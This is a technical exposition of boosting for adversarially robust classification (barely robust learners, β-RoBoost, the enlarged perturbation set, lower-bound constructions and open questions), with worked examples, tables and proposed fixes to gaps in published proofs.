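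The learner can make at most one error in 200 on each D_t separately. By the thirtieth round, D_t may contain only the 5% of inputs on which none of the previous 29 classifiers was robust. These could well be the hardest inputs to classify, but the learner still has to be right on 99.5% of them and robust on a tenth of them.

The table below gives the requirements for other values of β and ε. The last column is an upper limit on the number of examples drawn from D, as a multiple of m, the number of examples the learner trains on in each round.

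| Share β | Target risk ε | Calls T | Permitted natural error ε′ | Examples drawn, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.025 | 240 m |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.005 | 1,200 m |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 53 | 0.0005 | 21,200 m |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 300 | 0.0005 | 12,000 m |

A target ten times as strict requires less than twice as many calls, because T depends on the logarithm of 1/ε. The amount of data needed grows much more. The multiple of m rises from 1,200 to 21,200, and m also rises because the learner has to reach a natural error of 0.0005 instead of 0.005.

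β-RoBoost needs far fewer classifiers than α-Boost. For a learner that is robustly correct on two thirds of the inputs, α-Boost needed 333 rounds on 1,000 training examples. With β = 2/3 and a target risk of 0.1, β-RoBoost needs five. However, it requires a stronger learner, one that is robustly correct on two thirds of the inputs with respect to the enlarged set.

### How many examples the filter uses

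When a share u of the inputs is uncovered, the filter needs 1/u draws on average for each example it keeps, so the search takes longer as u shrinks. In the worked case, if every round covers exactly a tenth of the remainder, the last round needs about 21 draws per kept example, and the thirty rounds together need about 203m draws on average. The limit of 1,200m is about six times higher because it allows 4/ε = 40 draws per kept example in every round.

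The limit of 4m/ε draws per round also serves as a stopping rule. If at least ε/2 of the inputs are uncovered, collecting the m kept examples takes at most 2m/ε draws on average. The probability that it takes more than 4m/ε is at most e^(−m/4), which is at most δ/(2T) because m is at least 4 ln(2T/δ). So when a round exceeds the limit, the uncovered share is very probably already below ε/2, in which case the classifiers trained so far meet the target. Because the algorithm can stop early, Montasser restates the theorem with "at most" ln(2/ε)/β calls.

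In each round, the learner may fail with probability δ/(2T), and the filter may stop too soon with the same probability. Over T rounds, these probabilities add up to δ, the failure probability the theorem allows.

In the published pseudocode, the limit of 4/ε draws is inside the loop that searches for each example. Followed literally, the pseudocode would stop too early. With ε = 0.1 and a tenth of the inputs uncovered, 40 draws in a row miss all the uncovered inputs about 1.5% of the time. A round that needs 1,000 examples would almost certainly include such a run and stop, leaving twice as many inputs uncovered as the proof allows. The proof's calculation applies the limit to the whole round, as in step 4 above.

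### Unlabelled data and shrinking radii

Since the filter ignores labels, only training needs them. Blum and colleagues use this in β-URoBoost, a variant of β-RoBoost for unlabelled data. It first calls the learner once on labelled examples to get a classifier g with natural error at most βε/4. This g only needs to be robust on the usual share β of inputs. The algorithm then runs β-RoBoost on unlabelled inputs, using g's predictions as labels. The learner must therefore tolerate some wrong labels in its training data, which is a stronger requirement than barely robust learning.

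The proof assumes that g's error rate on the filtered data stays as low as on D, but filtering can raise it. With β = ε = 0.1, g is wrong on up to 0.25% of natural inputs. If those inputs are among the last to be covered, they can make up 5% of the training data when only 5% of the inputs remain. Passing on g's mistakes could then add 0.0025 to the error in each of 30 rounds, or 0.075 over all rounds, compared with 0.025 in the published bound. The total error would be about 0.14, which misses the target of 0.1. A more accurate g fixes this. Here, its error rate has to be about a third as large, and the learner has to tolerate the higher rate of wrong labels in late rounds.

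Another variant lets the protected radius shrink from round to round, because inputs of different classes may lie so close together in some regions that robustness at the full radius is hard to learn. Blum and colleagues sketch a cascade in which h₁ has to be constant within distance γ of a share of the inputs, h₂ within γ/2 of a share of the remainder, h₃ within γ/4, and so on. By the same argument as before, each input is protected up to half the distance within which its classifier is constant. Apart from natural errors, the inputs that h₁ covers are therefore safe against perturbations up to γ/2, and those that h₂ covers up to γ/4. The uncovered share still shrinks by a factor of 1 − β per round, provided that the learner keeps achieving robustness at the smaller radii. Blum and colleagues suggest using support vector machines, which choose the linear classifier with the largest margin,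 so each round would maximize the margin on the remaining inputs.

### Two layers of boosting

β-RoBoost requires a natural error of at most βε/2, where ε is the target robust risk, so a lower target requires a lower natural error. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.00005, or one input in 20,000. Blum and colleagues avoid such a strict limit by using β-RoBoost only to reach a robust risk of 1/3, then using α-Boost to reduce the risk to ε.

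β-RoBoost meets α-Boost's requirement for a learner (robust risk at most 1/3 with probability at least 2/3) if it runs with ε = δ = 1/3. It then makes ln(6)/β calls to the barely robust learner, with a permitted natural error of β/6 and a failure probability of β/(6 ln 6) per call. For β = 0.1 this means 18 calls, a natural error of 1.7% and a failure probability of 0.9%. After 18 rounds, at most 15% of the inputs are uncovered and at most 16.7% suffer from natural errors, which together is just under a third.

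α-Boost starts with a training set S and treats the whole of β-RoBoost as its learner. In each of its rounds, it assigns weights to the examples in S, and β-RoBoost draws from S according to those weights, filters, and returns a cascade. The weighted training set counts as a robustly realizable distribution, since c makes no robust errors on any example in it. The final classifier is a majority vote of cascades, and the earlier proof for α-Boost applies to it.

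Only the inner layer uses the enlarged set. In that layer, the cascade turns steady predictions on the enlarged set into correct predictions on U for examples carrying two thirds of the weight. α-Boost then uses only U.

The permitted natural error stays at β/6 even when the final target is smaller, because the inner layer's target is always 1/3. A smaller final target instead requires more calls to the learner. With 1,000 training examples, α-Boost builds 333 cascades of 18 classifiers each, or about 6,000 classifiers. With a million examples, it builds 665 cascades, or about 12,000 classifiers. Redrawing after failed rounds adds more calls.

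For moderate targets, the two-layer version also has a much weaker guarantee for the same amount of data. Suppose the barely robust learner needs 5/ε′ examples to reach a natural error of ε′, so 300 examples for 1/60 and 1,000 for 0.005. With β = 0.1 and a target robust risk of 0.1, β-RoBoost alone then needs at most 1.2 million examples. In the two-layer version, each cascade is determined by the 18 × 300 = 5,400 examples it trains on, and the compression bound guarantees a robust risk of 0.1 only at about 1.1 billion training examples. With these numbers, the two-layer version needs less data only for targets below about 0.0002. It eventually needs less because, under this assumption, its data requirement grows roughly like 1/ε, up to logarithms, while that of β-RoBoost alone grows roughly like 1/ε².

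## Must the perturbation set be larger, and by how much?

β-RoBoost needs classifiers that are constant on the enlarged perturbation set, even though the cascade only has to withstand the original adversary. For learners that are robust on less than half of the inputs, no method can avoid this stronger requirement in general. Blum and colleagues show this with a class of labelling rules on which a simple learner is right on half of the inputs under attack and no learner can be right on more than half (Theorem 6 in the conference version of their paper, Theorem 8 in the preprint). A boosting method that needed only robustness on the original set would have to exceed that limit.

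### A plus point, a minus point and a point between them

The inputs come in infinitely many triples. Triple n has a plus point aₙ, a minus point bₙ and a middle point zₙ. The adversary can move either end to the middle, or the middle to either end, but cannot leave the triple:

U(aₙ) = {aₙ, zₙ}, U(bₙ) = {bₙ, zₙ}, U(zₙ) = {aₙ, bₙ, zₙ}.

Every rule in the class labels all the aₙ plus and all the bₙ minus. The rules differ only at the middle points, and the class contains a rule for every combination of middle labels.

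Suppose the true rule c labels z₇ plus. On a robustly realizable distribution, b₇ then has probability zero, because the adversary could move it to z₇, which c labels differently. The middle point z₇ also has probability zero, because the adversary could move it to b₇. Only a₇ can occur as a natural input. If c labels z₇ minus, only b₇ can occur. Each triple therefore has one possible natural input, whose label is also the correct label for the middle point.

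A learner can avoid natural errors on this class without any data by labelling each aₙ plus and each bₙ minus. The middle labels are harder, and the learner that Blum and colleagues use chooses each one by tossing a fair coin. Wherever the toss gives the wrong label, the adversary wins by moving the natural input to the middle, so on average the classifier is robust on half of the probability mass.

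Running the learner again on the triples where it failed doesn't help. New coin flips give the correct middle label on about half of those, so after ten rounds all but 0.1% of the triples have at least one classifier that labels the middle correctly. But the classifiers disagree at zₙ, and nothing about zₙ indicates which is right. In the earlier example with five inputs, zᵢ could only have come from xᵢ, so a selective classifier could rely on its label for xᵢ. Here zₙ may have come from aₙ or bₙ, which every classifier labels differently, so every selective classifier abstains at every middle point.

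The enlarged set of aₙ is the whole triple. A classifier that is constant on it must give aₙ and bₙ the same label, and if the triple is missing from the training data, that label is wrong for the natural input half of the time. So a learner that guesses in order to be robust on the enlarged set also makes errors on natural inputs. This also affects how accurate a barely robust learner must be.

### Why no learner gets below one half

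For any learner and any number m of training examples, we choose N triples, with N much larger than m, and pick each triple's correct middle label by a separate fair coin toss. Let D be the uniform distribution on the N natural inputs that these labels allow.

The m examples come from at most m triples and carry no information about the rest. In an unseen triple, the classifier's middle label is therefore wrong with probability one half, whatever the learner does. This gives

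expected robust risk ≥ ½ · (1 − m/N),

which approaches one half as N grows. Since this is an average over all the ways of choosing the middle labels, at least one choice is this bad for the learner.

Errors on unseen triples are independent, so the learner's error rate on them is nearly always close to one half, not just on average. With 1,000 examples and a million triples, at least 999,000 triples are unseen, and the learner gets about 499,500 of them wrong. A robust risk of 0.49 would require at most 490,000 errors, which is 19 standard deviations below the mean and has a probability under 10⁻⁷⁸. More examples don't help, because N can always be made larger. So for any target risk below one half, every learner has some rule in the class on which it almost certainly fails.

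### The robust shattering dimension

Blum and colleagues derive the impossibility from a more general condition in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019). A class robustly shatters the points z₁, …, z_k if each zᵢ has two possible origins, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻, such that for every choice of labels y₁, …, y_k, some rule in the class gives the label yᵢ to the whole perturbation set of the matching origin (xᵢ⁺ if yᵢ is plus, xᵢ⁻ if it is minus), for all i at once. The robust shattering dimension is the largest k for which such points exist.

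In the triples, aₙ and bₙ are the two origins of zₙ. The class has a rule for every combination of middle labels, so it robustly shatters any number of middle points and has infinite dimension.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro prove that reaching a robust risk of ε on a class of dimension d requires a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε, so no learner succeeds for small ε if d is infinite. Their proof puts nearly all of the probability on one point and spreads 8ε over the others, which is possible only for ε up to 1/8. The limit of one half that Blum and colleagues state follows from the argument from unseen triples, but not from this proof alone.

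A simpler dimension would be the largest number of points such that, for every way of assigning them plus or minus, some rule in the class gives each point's entire perturbation set its assigned label. Here no rule labels all of U(aₙ) minus or all of U(bₙ) plus, so this dimension is zero even though the class is not robustly learnable.

Robustly shattered points are also shattered in the ordinary sense, because the rule that gives yᵢ to a whole perturbation set also gives it to zᵢ. The robust shattering dimension is therefore never larger than the VC dimension, so classes of finite VC dimension, which Hanneke and Shaeiri and Montasser learn without a barely robust learner, cannot contain infinitely many such triples. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) describe a conjecture, unresolved when they wrote, that a finite robust shattering dimension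 is not enough for robust learning. They proved the corresponding statement for learners that a computer can run, using a computable version of the dimension. A different quantity, defined through a graph of the possible data sets, determines exactly which classes are robustly learnable. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) attributes it to later work by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro.

### From one half on average to a guarantee

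The published proof has a gap. A barely robust learner must reach its share β with probability at least 1 − δ, but the coin-tossing learner reaches one half only on average. If a single triple has all the probability, the classifier is robust on everything or on nothing, each with probability one half. For δ below one half, the learner fails the definition for every β above zero. Montasser gives the same proof in his thesis.

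The learner can fix this by using the training data. When it sees a natural input from a triple, it assigns that input's label to the middle point, and it tosses coins only for triples it has not seen. After one example, it no longer tosses a coin for the triple that had all the probability.

Does this work for every distribution? Let wₙ be the probability of triple n. The classifier is robust on all the seen triples and on average on half of the unseen ones, so its expected share is at least one half. Only the coins can push it lower, and an unseen triple adds wₙ²/4 to the variance. The learner misses triple n with probability (1 − wₙ)^m, so the expected variance is

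¼ · Σ wₙ² (1 − wₙ)^m ≤ 1/(4em),

because w(1 − w)^m is never more than 1/(em) and the probabilities wₙ add up to 1. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share falls more than t below one half with probability at most 1/(4emt²). For β = 0.45 and δ = 0.05, about 740 examples are enough, however the probability is distributed over the triples. The natural error is still zero.

An even simpler learner gives every middle point the label that was more common in training. It is robust on every natural input with that label, which is about half of all natural inputs or more. With 600 examples, this share is at least 45% with probability 95%.

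Either learner reaches any β below one half, but no learner reaches exactly one half on this class with high probability. When many triples are equally likely, fewer than half of the guesses are correct about half the time. The theorem as published, with β = 1/2, is therefore slightly too strong for this example. The conclusion hardly changes, since a guarantee below half on the original set is still not enough for boosting in general.

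### No factor below two is enough

For balls of radius γ, the enlarged set has radius 2γ. Would 1.5γ do, or 1.9γ? The triples show that it would not.

Suppose that the only possible inputs are the points of these triples, that each triple lies on a line with its points γ apart and zₙ in the middle, and that different triples are far from each other. The ball of radius γ around aₙ contains only aₙ and zₙ, as before. Because bₙ is 2γ away from aₙ, every radius from γ up to but not including 2γ gives the same perturbation sets. The repaired learner is therefore robust at radius 1.9γ on any share below one half, with no natural error, but still no learner gets a robust risk below one half at radius γ. At radius 2γ, the ball around aₙ also contains bₙ, and the example no longer works.

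The result also holds when every real number is a possible input, so it doesn't depend on using an odd space such as a line with almost all of its points missing. Let γ = 1, and put triples at 0, 1, 2, then at 10, 11, 12, and so on. Each rule can give the middle points 1, 11, 21, … any labels. All rules agree on the other points, labeling those in the intervals (1, 3], (11, 13], (21, 23], … minus and the rest plus.

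The true label must be constant within distance 1 of a natural input. The only possible natural minus inputs are therefore 2, 12, 22, …, and each can occur only if its middle point is labeled minus. Likewise, 0 can be a natural input only if 1 is labeled plus. There are other natural plus inputs, such as −3 or 6, but every natural plus input is at least 2 away from each of 2, 12, 22, ….

Now let the radius r satisfy 1 ≤ r < 2. If plus is the more common label in training, the learner labels only the points 2, 12, 22, … minus, so its classifier is constant within r of every natural plus input. If minus is more common, the learner labels everything within r of those points minus, so its classifier is constant within r of every natural minus input. Neither classifier makes a natural error, since r is less than 2. This learner again reaches any share below one half at radius r, but the argument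 from unseen triples still rules out a robust risk below one half at radius 1.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had already used this geometry, with closed balls that touch at a single point, to show that the simpler dimension is not enough. The factor of two is a worst case over classes and distributions, so a smaller radius may work just as well on data where few inputs lie close to 2γ from the other class.

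### How much larger is the enlarged set?

If the adversary adds a vector from a symmetric set B, the enlarged set is x + B + B, as described earlier. When B is also convex, B + B is B at twice the size. If the adversary may overwrite up to k pixels, the enlarged set allows changes to 2k pixels. Doubling the size can still increase the volume enormously. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by about 10⁹²⁵. Blum and colleagues think of the enlarged set as doubling the adversary's power, and they knew of no case where it was much larger than the original set by that measure.

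Such cases arise when the adversary's moves cannot be reversed. Suppose the input is a text of ten different words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the adversary may delete at most one word. The input then has 11 possible perturbations, which are the text itself and ten texts of nine words.

The enlarged set contains every text that the adversary could turn into one of these 11. A given nine-word text can result from 499,991 texts of ten words (there are ten places to insert a word and 50,000 words to insert, less nine duplicates). Over the ten possible deletions, and without counting any text twice, the enlarged set contains:

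| Length of text | Number in the enlarged set |
|---|---|
| 9 words | 10 |
| 10 words | 4,999,892 |
| 11 words | 549,990 |
| Total | 5,549,892 |

That is about half a million times as many texts as the adversary can produce. With two successive moves, the adversary could reach at most 56 texts, so "twice the power" no longer describes the enlarged set. The adversary can only delete words, but the enlarged set also contains every text that differs from the original by one replaced word.

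The assumptions are strong in this example. The adversary can turn both "a good film" and "a bad film" into "a film" by deleting a word, so a distribution that contains both with opposite labels is not robustly realizable. A classifier that is constant on the enlarged set must keep the same label when any single word is replaced, even though the adversary cannot replace words.

An adversary who may insert at most one word has the same enlarged set as one who may delete at most one. If two ten-word texts can both be cut to the same nine words, then adding both missing words to those nine gives an eleven-word text that either text can become by one insertion, and the reverse also holds. But the inserting adversary starts with 549,991 perturbations, so its enlarged set is only about ten times as large as its original one.

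A larger perturbation set increases the computation β-RoBoost needs but does not change its bound on the robust risk. To label a nine-word text, each selective classifier has to check whether its underlying classifier gives the same label to about 500,000 possible originals. A cascade of 30 may therefore need 15 million evaluations for one prediction, unless many texts can be certified at once.

### Cascades with shrinking radii

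The variant of β-RoBoost with shrinking radii (γ, γ/2, γ/4 and so on) protects each input up to half the distance within which its classifier is constant. In the text, Blum and colleagues claim protection up to the full distance, which is γ for inputs covered in the first stage and γ/2 for those covered in the second. Their inequality supports only half that distance, and a cascade of this kind cannot guarantee more in general.

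The two-point example shows why, with 0 labelled plus, 2.5 labelled minus and γ = 1. Suppose the first classifier labels points up to 1 plus and all others minus. Its label is constant within distance 1 of both natural inputs, so the first stage covers both and there is no second classifier. The first stage's selective classifier checks a radius of 1/2, so it abstains on points above 0.5 and up to 1.5. An adversary can force an abstention by moving 0 to 1, or 2.5 to 1.5. The cascade then returns its fixed label, which is wrong for one of the two inputs. If the adversary can move inputs by at most 1/2, the cascade labels both correctly.

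In general, an input that stage t covers is protected up to γ/2^t. Earlier selective classifiers check larger radii, so the original input is always among the points they check, and the proof for a fixed radius still applies. To protect the first group up to the full γ, the first classifier must be constant within 2γ.

For images, with γ = 8/255 and β = 0.3, the guarantees are as follows, apart from natural errors:

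| Stage | Classifier constant within | Protected up to | Inputs with at least this protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | 4/255 | 30% |
| 2 | 4/255 | 2/255 | 51% |
| 3 | 2/255 | 1/255 | 66% |
| 4 | 1/255 | 0.5/255 | 76% |

The variant adapts to how close the classes are. If an input is at distance s from the nearest input of the other class, no classifier can protect both beyond s/2. For s up to γ, the first stage with a radius below s has a radius of at least s/2. An input covered at that stage is therefore protected up to at least s/4, half of the best possible distance.

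However, the radii shrink quickly. Starting from 8/255, the radius is below 1/255 from the fourth stage onwards. Ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so an adversary can't make a change that small to such a file, and only the first three stages are useful. With β = 0.1, those stages are guaranteed to cover only 27% of the images.

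## Does strong robustness give the barely robust guarantee in return?

A classifier can withstand the original adversary everywhere and still have no robustness for the enlarged set. In the two-point example, the cut at 1.25 has zero robust risk at radius 1, but its label changes within distance 2 of both natural inputs. A strongly robust learner that returns this cut is therefore not a barely robust learner. Blum and colleagues prove that a simple change to its classifiers turns it into one (Theorem 4 in the conference version, Theorem 6 in the preprint):

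If a learner (ε, δ)-robustly learns a rule c with respect to U, for some ε below 1/4, then another learner ((1 − ε)/2, 2ε, 2δ)-barely-robustly learns c with respect to U⁻¹(U).

For example, a robust risk of at most 2% against the original adversary yields classifiers that are constant on the enlarged set for 49% of natural inputs, with a natural error of at most 4%. The theorem is the converse of the guarantee for β-RoBoost. Every class of rules with a strongly robust learner also has a learner that meets β-RoBoost's requirement of robustness on the enlarged set, so that requirement is not specific to the algorithm.

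### The expansion step

Let h be the classifier that the strongly robust learner returns. The new learner builds two classifiers from h and keeps one of them.

1. Collect all inputs that h robustly labels plus, meaning that h gives plus everywhere in their perturbation sets.
2. Define g₊ to be plus on the enlarged sets of all these inputs, and minus everywhere else.
3. Define g₋ in the same way with the labels exchanged.
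4. Draw fresh natural inputs and discard those outside h's robust region. If h labels at least half of the rest plus, return g₊. Otherwise return g₋.

Step 1 covers the whole input space X, not just the training data. Step 4 needs only h's labels, not the true ones, and on average it discards at most a fraction ε of the draws. The draws must be fresh because h depends on the original training data.

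If h robustly labels x as plus, then g₊ by construction labels every point in the enlarged set of x as plus, so x lies in the robust region of g₊ for that set.

g₊ agrees with h everywhere on h's robust region, so the expansion does not change the labels of natural minus inputs there. If h robustly labels x plus, g₊ also labels it plus, because x lies in its own enlarged set. Now suppose that h robustly labels x minus but g₊ labels it plus. Then x shares a perturbation z with some x′ that h robustly labels plus. Since z is in both U(x) and U(x′), h would have to label it both minus and plus, which is impossible.

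g₊ can therefore make a natural error on x only if h is constant on U(x) and wrong, or if h is not constant on U(x). Blum and colleagues bound the probability of each case by ε, which gives the 2ε in the theorem. If the adversary may leave x unchanged, both cases are robust errors of h, so the natural error is at most ε.

The robust region of h for the original set has probability at least 1 − ε. One of the two labels accounts for at least half of that probability, and the matching classifier is constant on the enlarged sets of all inputs in the region with that label. This gives β = (1 − ε)/2.

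For balls of radius γ in ordinary space, the classifier g₊ is plus at every point within γ of some ball of radius γ on which h is always plus. The plus region thus grows by γ, except that patches too thin to hold such a ball disappear.

### The expansion on the line

The cut at 1.25 robustly labels every point below 0.25 as plus. The enlarged sets of these points reach up to 2.25, so g₊ is a cut at 2.25. Likewise, the cut at 1.25 robustly labels every point from 2.25 upward as minus, so g₋ is a cut at 0.25.

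| Classifier | Plus below | Constant within 2 of the point 0 | Constant within 2 of the point 2.5 | Natural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1.25 | no | no | 0 |
| g₊ | 2.25 | yes | no | 0 |
| g₋ | 0.25 | no | yes | 0 |
| "always plus" | everywhere | yes | yes | 1/2 |

The restriction to robustly labelled inputs in step 1 matters. If we expanded around every point that h labels plus, the cut would move to 3.25 and the minus point at 2.5 would get the wrong label.

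h can be recovered from g₊ and g₋ together. The selective classifier built from g₊ outputs plus below 1.25 and minus from 3.25 on, and abstains in between. The one built from g₋ outputs minus from 1.25 on. A cascade that tries g₊ and then g₋ therefore reproduces the original cut at 1.25.

### A gap in the choice of label

The published proof sets the number of inputs to count in step 4 at (64/9) ln(1/δ), or 22 for δ = 0.05. According to the proof, the more common label in this sample is also the more common one in h's robust region, with probability at least 1 − δ. This cannot be right when the labels are nearly balanced. The error is in the exponent of Chernoff's bound, which contains a 1/2 where there should be a 2. With the 2, the exponent is zero when the labels are equally common, so the bound gives no information.

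Suppose h labels 60% of its robust region plus. A sample of 22 then has a majority of minus labels about 12% of the time. In those cases the learner returns g₋, which is only guaranteed to cover 40% of the region.

The repair costs more examples but leaves the conclusion intact. By Hoeffding's inequality, a count over ln(1/δ)/(2t²) inputs picks a label with a share of at least 1/2 − t, with probability at least 1 − δ. If we run the strongly robust learner at risk ε/2 and take t = ε/4, the covered share is at least

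(1 − ε/2)(1/2 − ε/4) = (1 − ε/2)²/2 ≥ (1 − ε)/2,

as the theorem promises. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 2,400 inputs instead of 22.

### Why only about half

On the line, even a cleverer construction could not cover more than half of the inputs. The enlarged sets of 0 and 2.5 overlap, so no classifier is right at both points and constant on both sets. Each point has probability one half, so a classifier with a natural error below one half must be right at both points and is therefore constant on at most one of the two sets.

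A barely robust learner must succeed on every robustly realizable distribution, so one such pair of points limits β to at most one half. For balls of radius γ, a plus and a minus input form such a pair if both can occur as natural inputs and they are more than 2γ but at most 4γ apart. The lower limit is needed for robust realizability. The theorem's (1 − ε)/2 therefore approaches the upper bound on β as ε approaches zero.

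*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives a two-point example in which the accurate classifier has a robust risk of 1, while any constant classifier has the lowest possible robust risk, 1/2. The line example looks similar at radius 2, where the cut at 1.25 has a robust risk of 1 and "always plus" has 1/2. But g₊ also has a robust risk of 1/2, and it makes no natural errors. Robust risk at radius 2 does not distinguish g₊ from "always plus", which is why the barely robust definition limits the natural error separately.

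*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) illustrates the same conflict with two intersecting balls. It lets the protected region vary from input to input, which keeps the accuracy of the best natural classifier. The expansion step instead keeps a fixed radius and gives up one of the labels.

The ceiling disappears if the classes are far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), which Blum and colleagues cite for the distances between classes in image data, proves that a classifier can be both accurate and robust at radius r if the classes are at least 2r apart. With r = 2γ, full robustness on the enlarged set is therefore possible when the classes are more than 4γ apart. Even a few closer pairs can matter, because β-RoBoost retrains on the inputs that earlier classifiers did not cover, and those inputs may be the close pairs.

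### More than two labels

With k labels, the construction expands one label at a time and can leave h's labels unchanged outside the expanded region. The most common label covers at least 1/k of h's robust region, so Blum and colleagues get β = (1 − ε)/k.

In a space with enough dimensions, no construction can do much better. In k − 1 dimensions, k equally likely points, each with a different label, can all be 3γ apart. Their perturbation sets are disjoint, but any two of their enlarged sets overlap. A classifier that is right at all k points can therefore be constant on at most one enlarged set.

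Fewer such conflicts can occur on a line. With γ = 1 and three differently labelled points at 0, 2.5 and 5, the enlarged sets of 0 and 5 do not overlap. A classifier can be constant on each of them and still be right at 2.5, so it covers two thirds of the inputs, while the construction guarantees about one third.

The guaranteed β is small when there are many labels. A robust risk of 5% gives β = 9.5% for ten labels and 0.095% for 1,000. If we ran β-RoBoost on these learners with a target robust risk of 10%, it would need 32 rounds for ten labels and about 3,150 for 1,000. With infinitely many labels, the construction guarantees no positive β, because even the most common label can be arbitrarily rare.

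### The equivalence

Blum and colleagues combine the converse with the guarantee for β-RoBoost to reach their main conclusion, that a class of rules is strongly robustly learnable with respect to U if and only if it is barely robustly learnable with respect to U⁻¹(U).

"Barely robustly learnable" here means that, for some β above zero, a learner is accurate and reliable enough for the two-layer version of boosting. The accuracy required depends on β. In the converse, the natural error can be made as small as we like.

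With two labels, a class therefore either has learners with β arbitrarily close to one half on the enlarged set, or has no learner that meets those requirements for any β, however small. The triples with freely chosen middle labels fall in the second case, because no learner gets their robust risk below one half.

Montasser, Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that every class of finite VC dimension is strongly robustly learnable for every perturbation set, so by the expansion step each such class also has a barely robust learner.

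The equivalence guarantees that a suitable learner exists, but it may not be the one we started with. For example, adversarial training may not be barely robust even if some other method is strongly robust. The equivalence also assumes robustly realizable data. Blum and colleagues note that a known reduction extends it to the agnostic setting, where even the best rule in the class may have some robust risk and the learner only has to do nearly as well as that rule. But the reduction does not use the barely robust learner efficiently, and they leave open how to boost efficiently in that setting.

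### Boosting robustness on the enlarged set

Chaining the two directions can raise a barely robust learner's β. Suppose a learner has β = 0.1 on the enlarged set and a natural error of at most 1.7%. β-RoBoost turns it into a learner with a robust risk of at most 1/3 against the original adversary, and α-Boost lowers this risk to, say, 5%. The expansion step then gives a classifier that is constant on the enlarged set for about 47.5% of natural inputs, with a natural error of at most 5%.

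The share has grown from 10% to nearly half. A smaller robust risk in the middle of the chain brings it closer to half, but another pass through the chain cannot take it past that. α-Boost cannot either, because it needs classifiers that are robustly correct with respect to the enlarged set on more than half of the inputs, and no such classifier exists on the line. Strong robustness for the original set can thus be achieved from a tiny β, but robustness for the enlarged set generally stops at one half.

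### Learnability and computation

The theorems cover the number of examples and calls to the learner, but not the time it takes to evaluate the resulting classifiers. To decide whether g₊ labels x plus, we have to find a z in U(x) and an x′ in U⁻¹(z) such that h is plus on all of U(x′). This is easy for a linear classifier and Euclidean balls, because the expansion just moves the separating plane by γ towards the minus side. For a neural network, even checking one candidate x′ can take a lot of computation. β-RoBoost has a similar problem, because its filter has to check whether a classifier is constant on an enlarged set.

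Blum and colleagues therefore asked whether the two learning tasks are also computationally equivalent, meaning that an efficient algorithm for either would give an efficient algorithm for the other. They left the question open in 2022, and Montasser listed it as open again in his 2023 thesis.

Learnability alone cannot settle this question. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task that a linear classifier solves efficiently when there is no adversary. A learner with unlimited computing time can also learn the task robustly from relatively few examples. But no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model, where algorithms see the data only through estimated averages, can learn it robustly, even for small perturbations.

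*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) shows a comparable gap assuming only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Its tasks on m-bit strings have efficient classifiers that tolerate perturbations of size m/8, but finding any non-trivial robust classifier is computationally hard. Neither result refutes computational equivalence, because barely robust learning may be just as hard on these tasks.

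Blum and colleagues suspect that efficient robust learning requires an efficient way to certify robustness, because a learner could not otherwise compute its robust loss. Montasser's later work on bagging weakens this argument. If the data are robustly realizable, he needs only an efficient solver for RERM. In the agnostic setting, he also requires that the robust loss be efficient to evaluate. But his learner returns a majority vote, and the expansion step would still have to find the inputs on which that vote is robust. This route alone therefore does not turn an efficient RERM solver into an efficient barely robust learner.

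## How accurate must the barely robust learner be on unperturbed inputs?

A barely robust learner needs a natural error below β/2, where β is the share of inputs on which its classifiers' predictions have to stay the same when the input is perturbed. If β = 0.1, the learner must be wrong on fewer than one in 20 unperturbed inputs. Above that limit, some classes of rules have a barely robust learner but no strongly robust one.

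The difficulty is that the robust region is defined without reference to the true label. If the natural error is as large as β, the classifier may be wrong on every input in the robust region. For example, a classifier with β = 0.1 and a natural error of 0.1 may be constant on the enlarged sets of 10% of the inputs and wrong on all of those inputs. β-RoBoost would filter them out and never correct them.

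With two labels, a learner that is always wrong on its robust region is still useful, because we can swap its labels. The worst case is a learner that is right on half of the region and wrong on the other half, because its labels there carry no information. This can happen with a natural error of only β/2.

### The questions left open in 2022

The two-layer method of Blum and colleagues works for any natural error below β/4, and they spell out the case β/6. They also asked whether the permitted error has to depend on β. Concretely, they asked whether we can always reach a robust risk of 1/3 given a learner with some small β and a natural error of 1/3.

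They also asked whether we can lower the natural error of such a learner from 1/3 to any chosen ε while keeping β fixed. Ordinary boosting lowers error by having several predictors vote, but if the predictors are constant around different inputs, their vote may not be constant around any of those inputs. Montasser still listed both questions as open in his 2023 thesis.

In the preprint, the first question has a natural error of 1/2 instead of 1/3, which makes it easy to settle. A learner that gives every input the more common training label is constant everywhere, and its natural error is at most about 1/2. Every class with two labels has such a learner, including the triples, where no learner gets its robust risk below 1/2. The triples also settle the version with 1/3, but the proof takes more work.

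### Below β/2, boosting works

After T rounds, the cascade from β-RoBoost has a robust risk of at most ε′/β + (1 − β)^T, where ε′ is the learner's natural error. If ε′ is below β/2, the first term is below 1/2, and the second goes to zero as T grows, so the sum falls below 1/2 after enough rounds. The cascade is then robustly correct on more than half of the inputs for any robustly realizable distribution, and α-Boost can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero.

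Let s = 1/2 − ε′/β be the distance from the limit. Then T = ln(2/s)/β rounds are enough to make the second term at most s/2, so the cascade is robustly correct on at least 1/2 + s/2 of the inputs. The learner must also be reliable enough that all T calls succeed reasonably often. α-Boost discards the cascades that fall short and draws new ones.

Blum and colleagues get β/4 because they divide the allowed risk equally between the two terms. We can make the second term as small as we like by running more rounds, which leaves nearly all of the allowed risk for natural errors.

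The method needs far more resources close to the limit. The table is for β = 0.1, with 100 classifiers in each cascade and 1,000 training examples.

| Natural error ε′ | Cascade robustly correct on at least | Cascades that α-Boost needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 70% | 240 |
| 4% | 60% | 830 |
| 4.5% | 55% | 3,040 |
| 4.9% | 51% | 70,800 |
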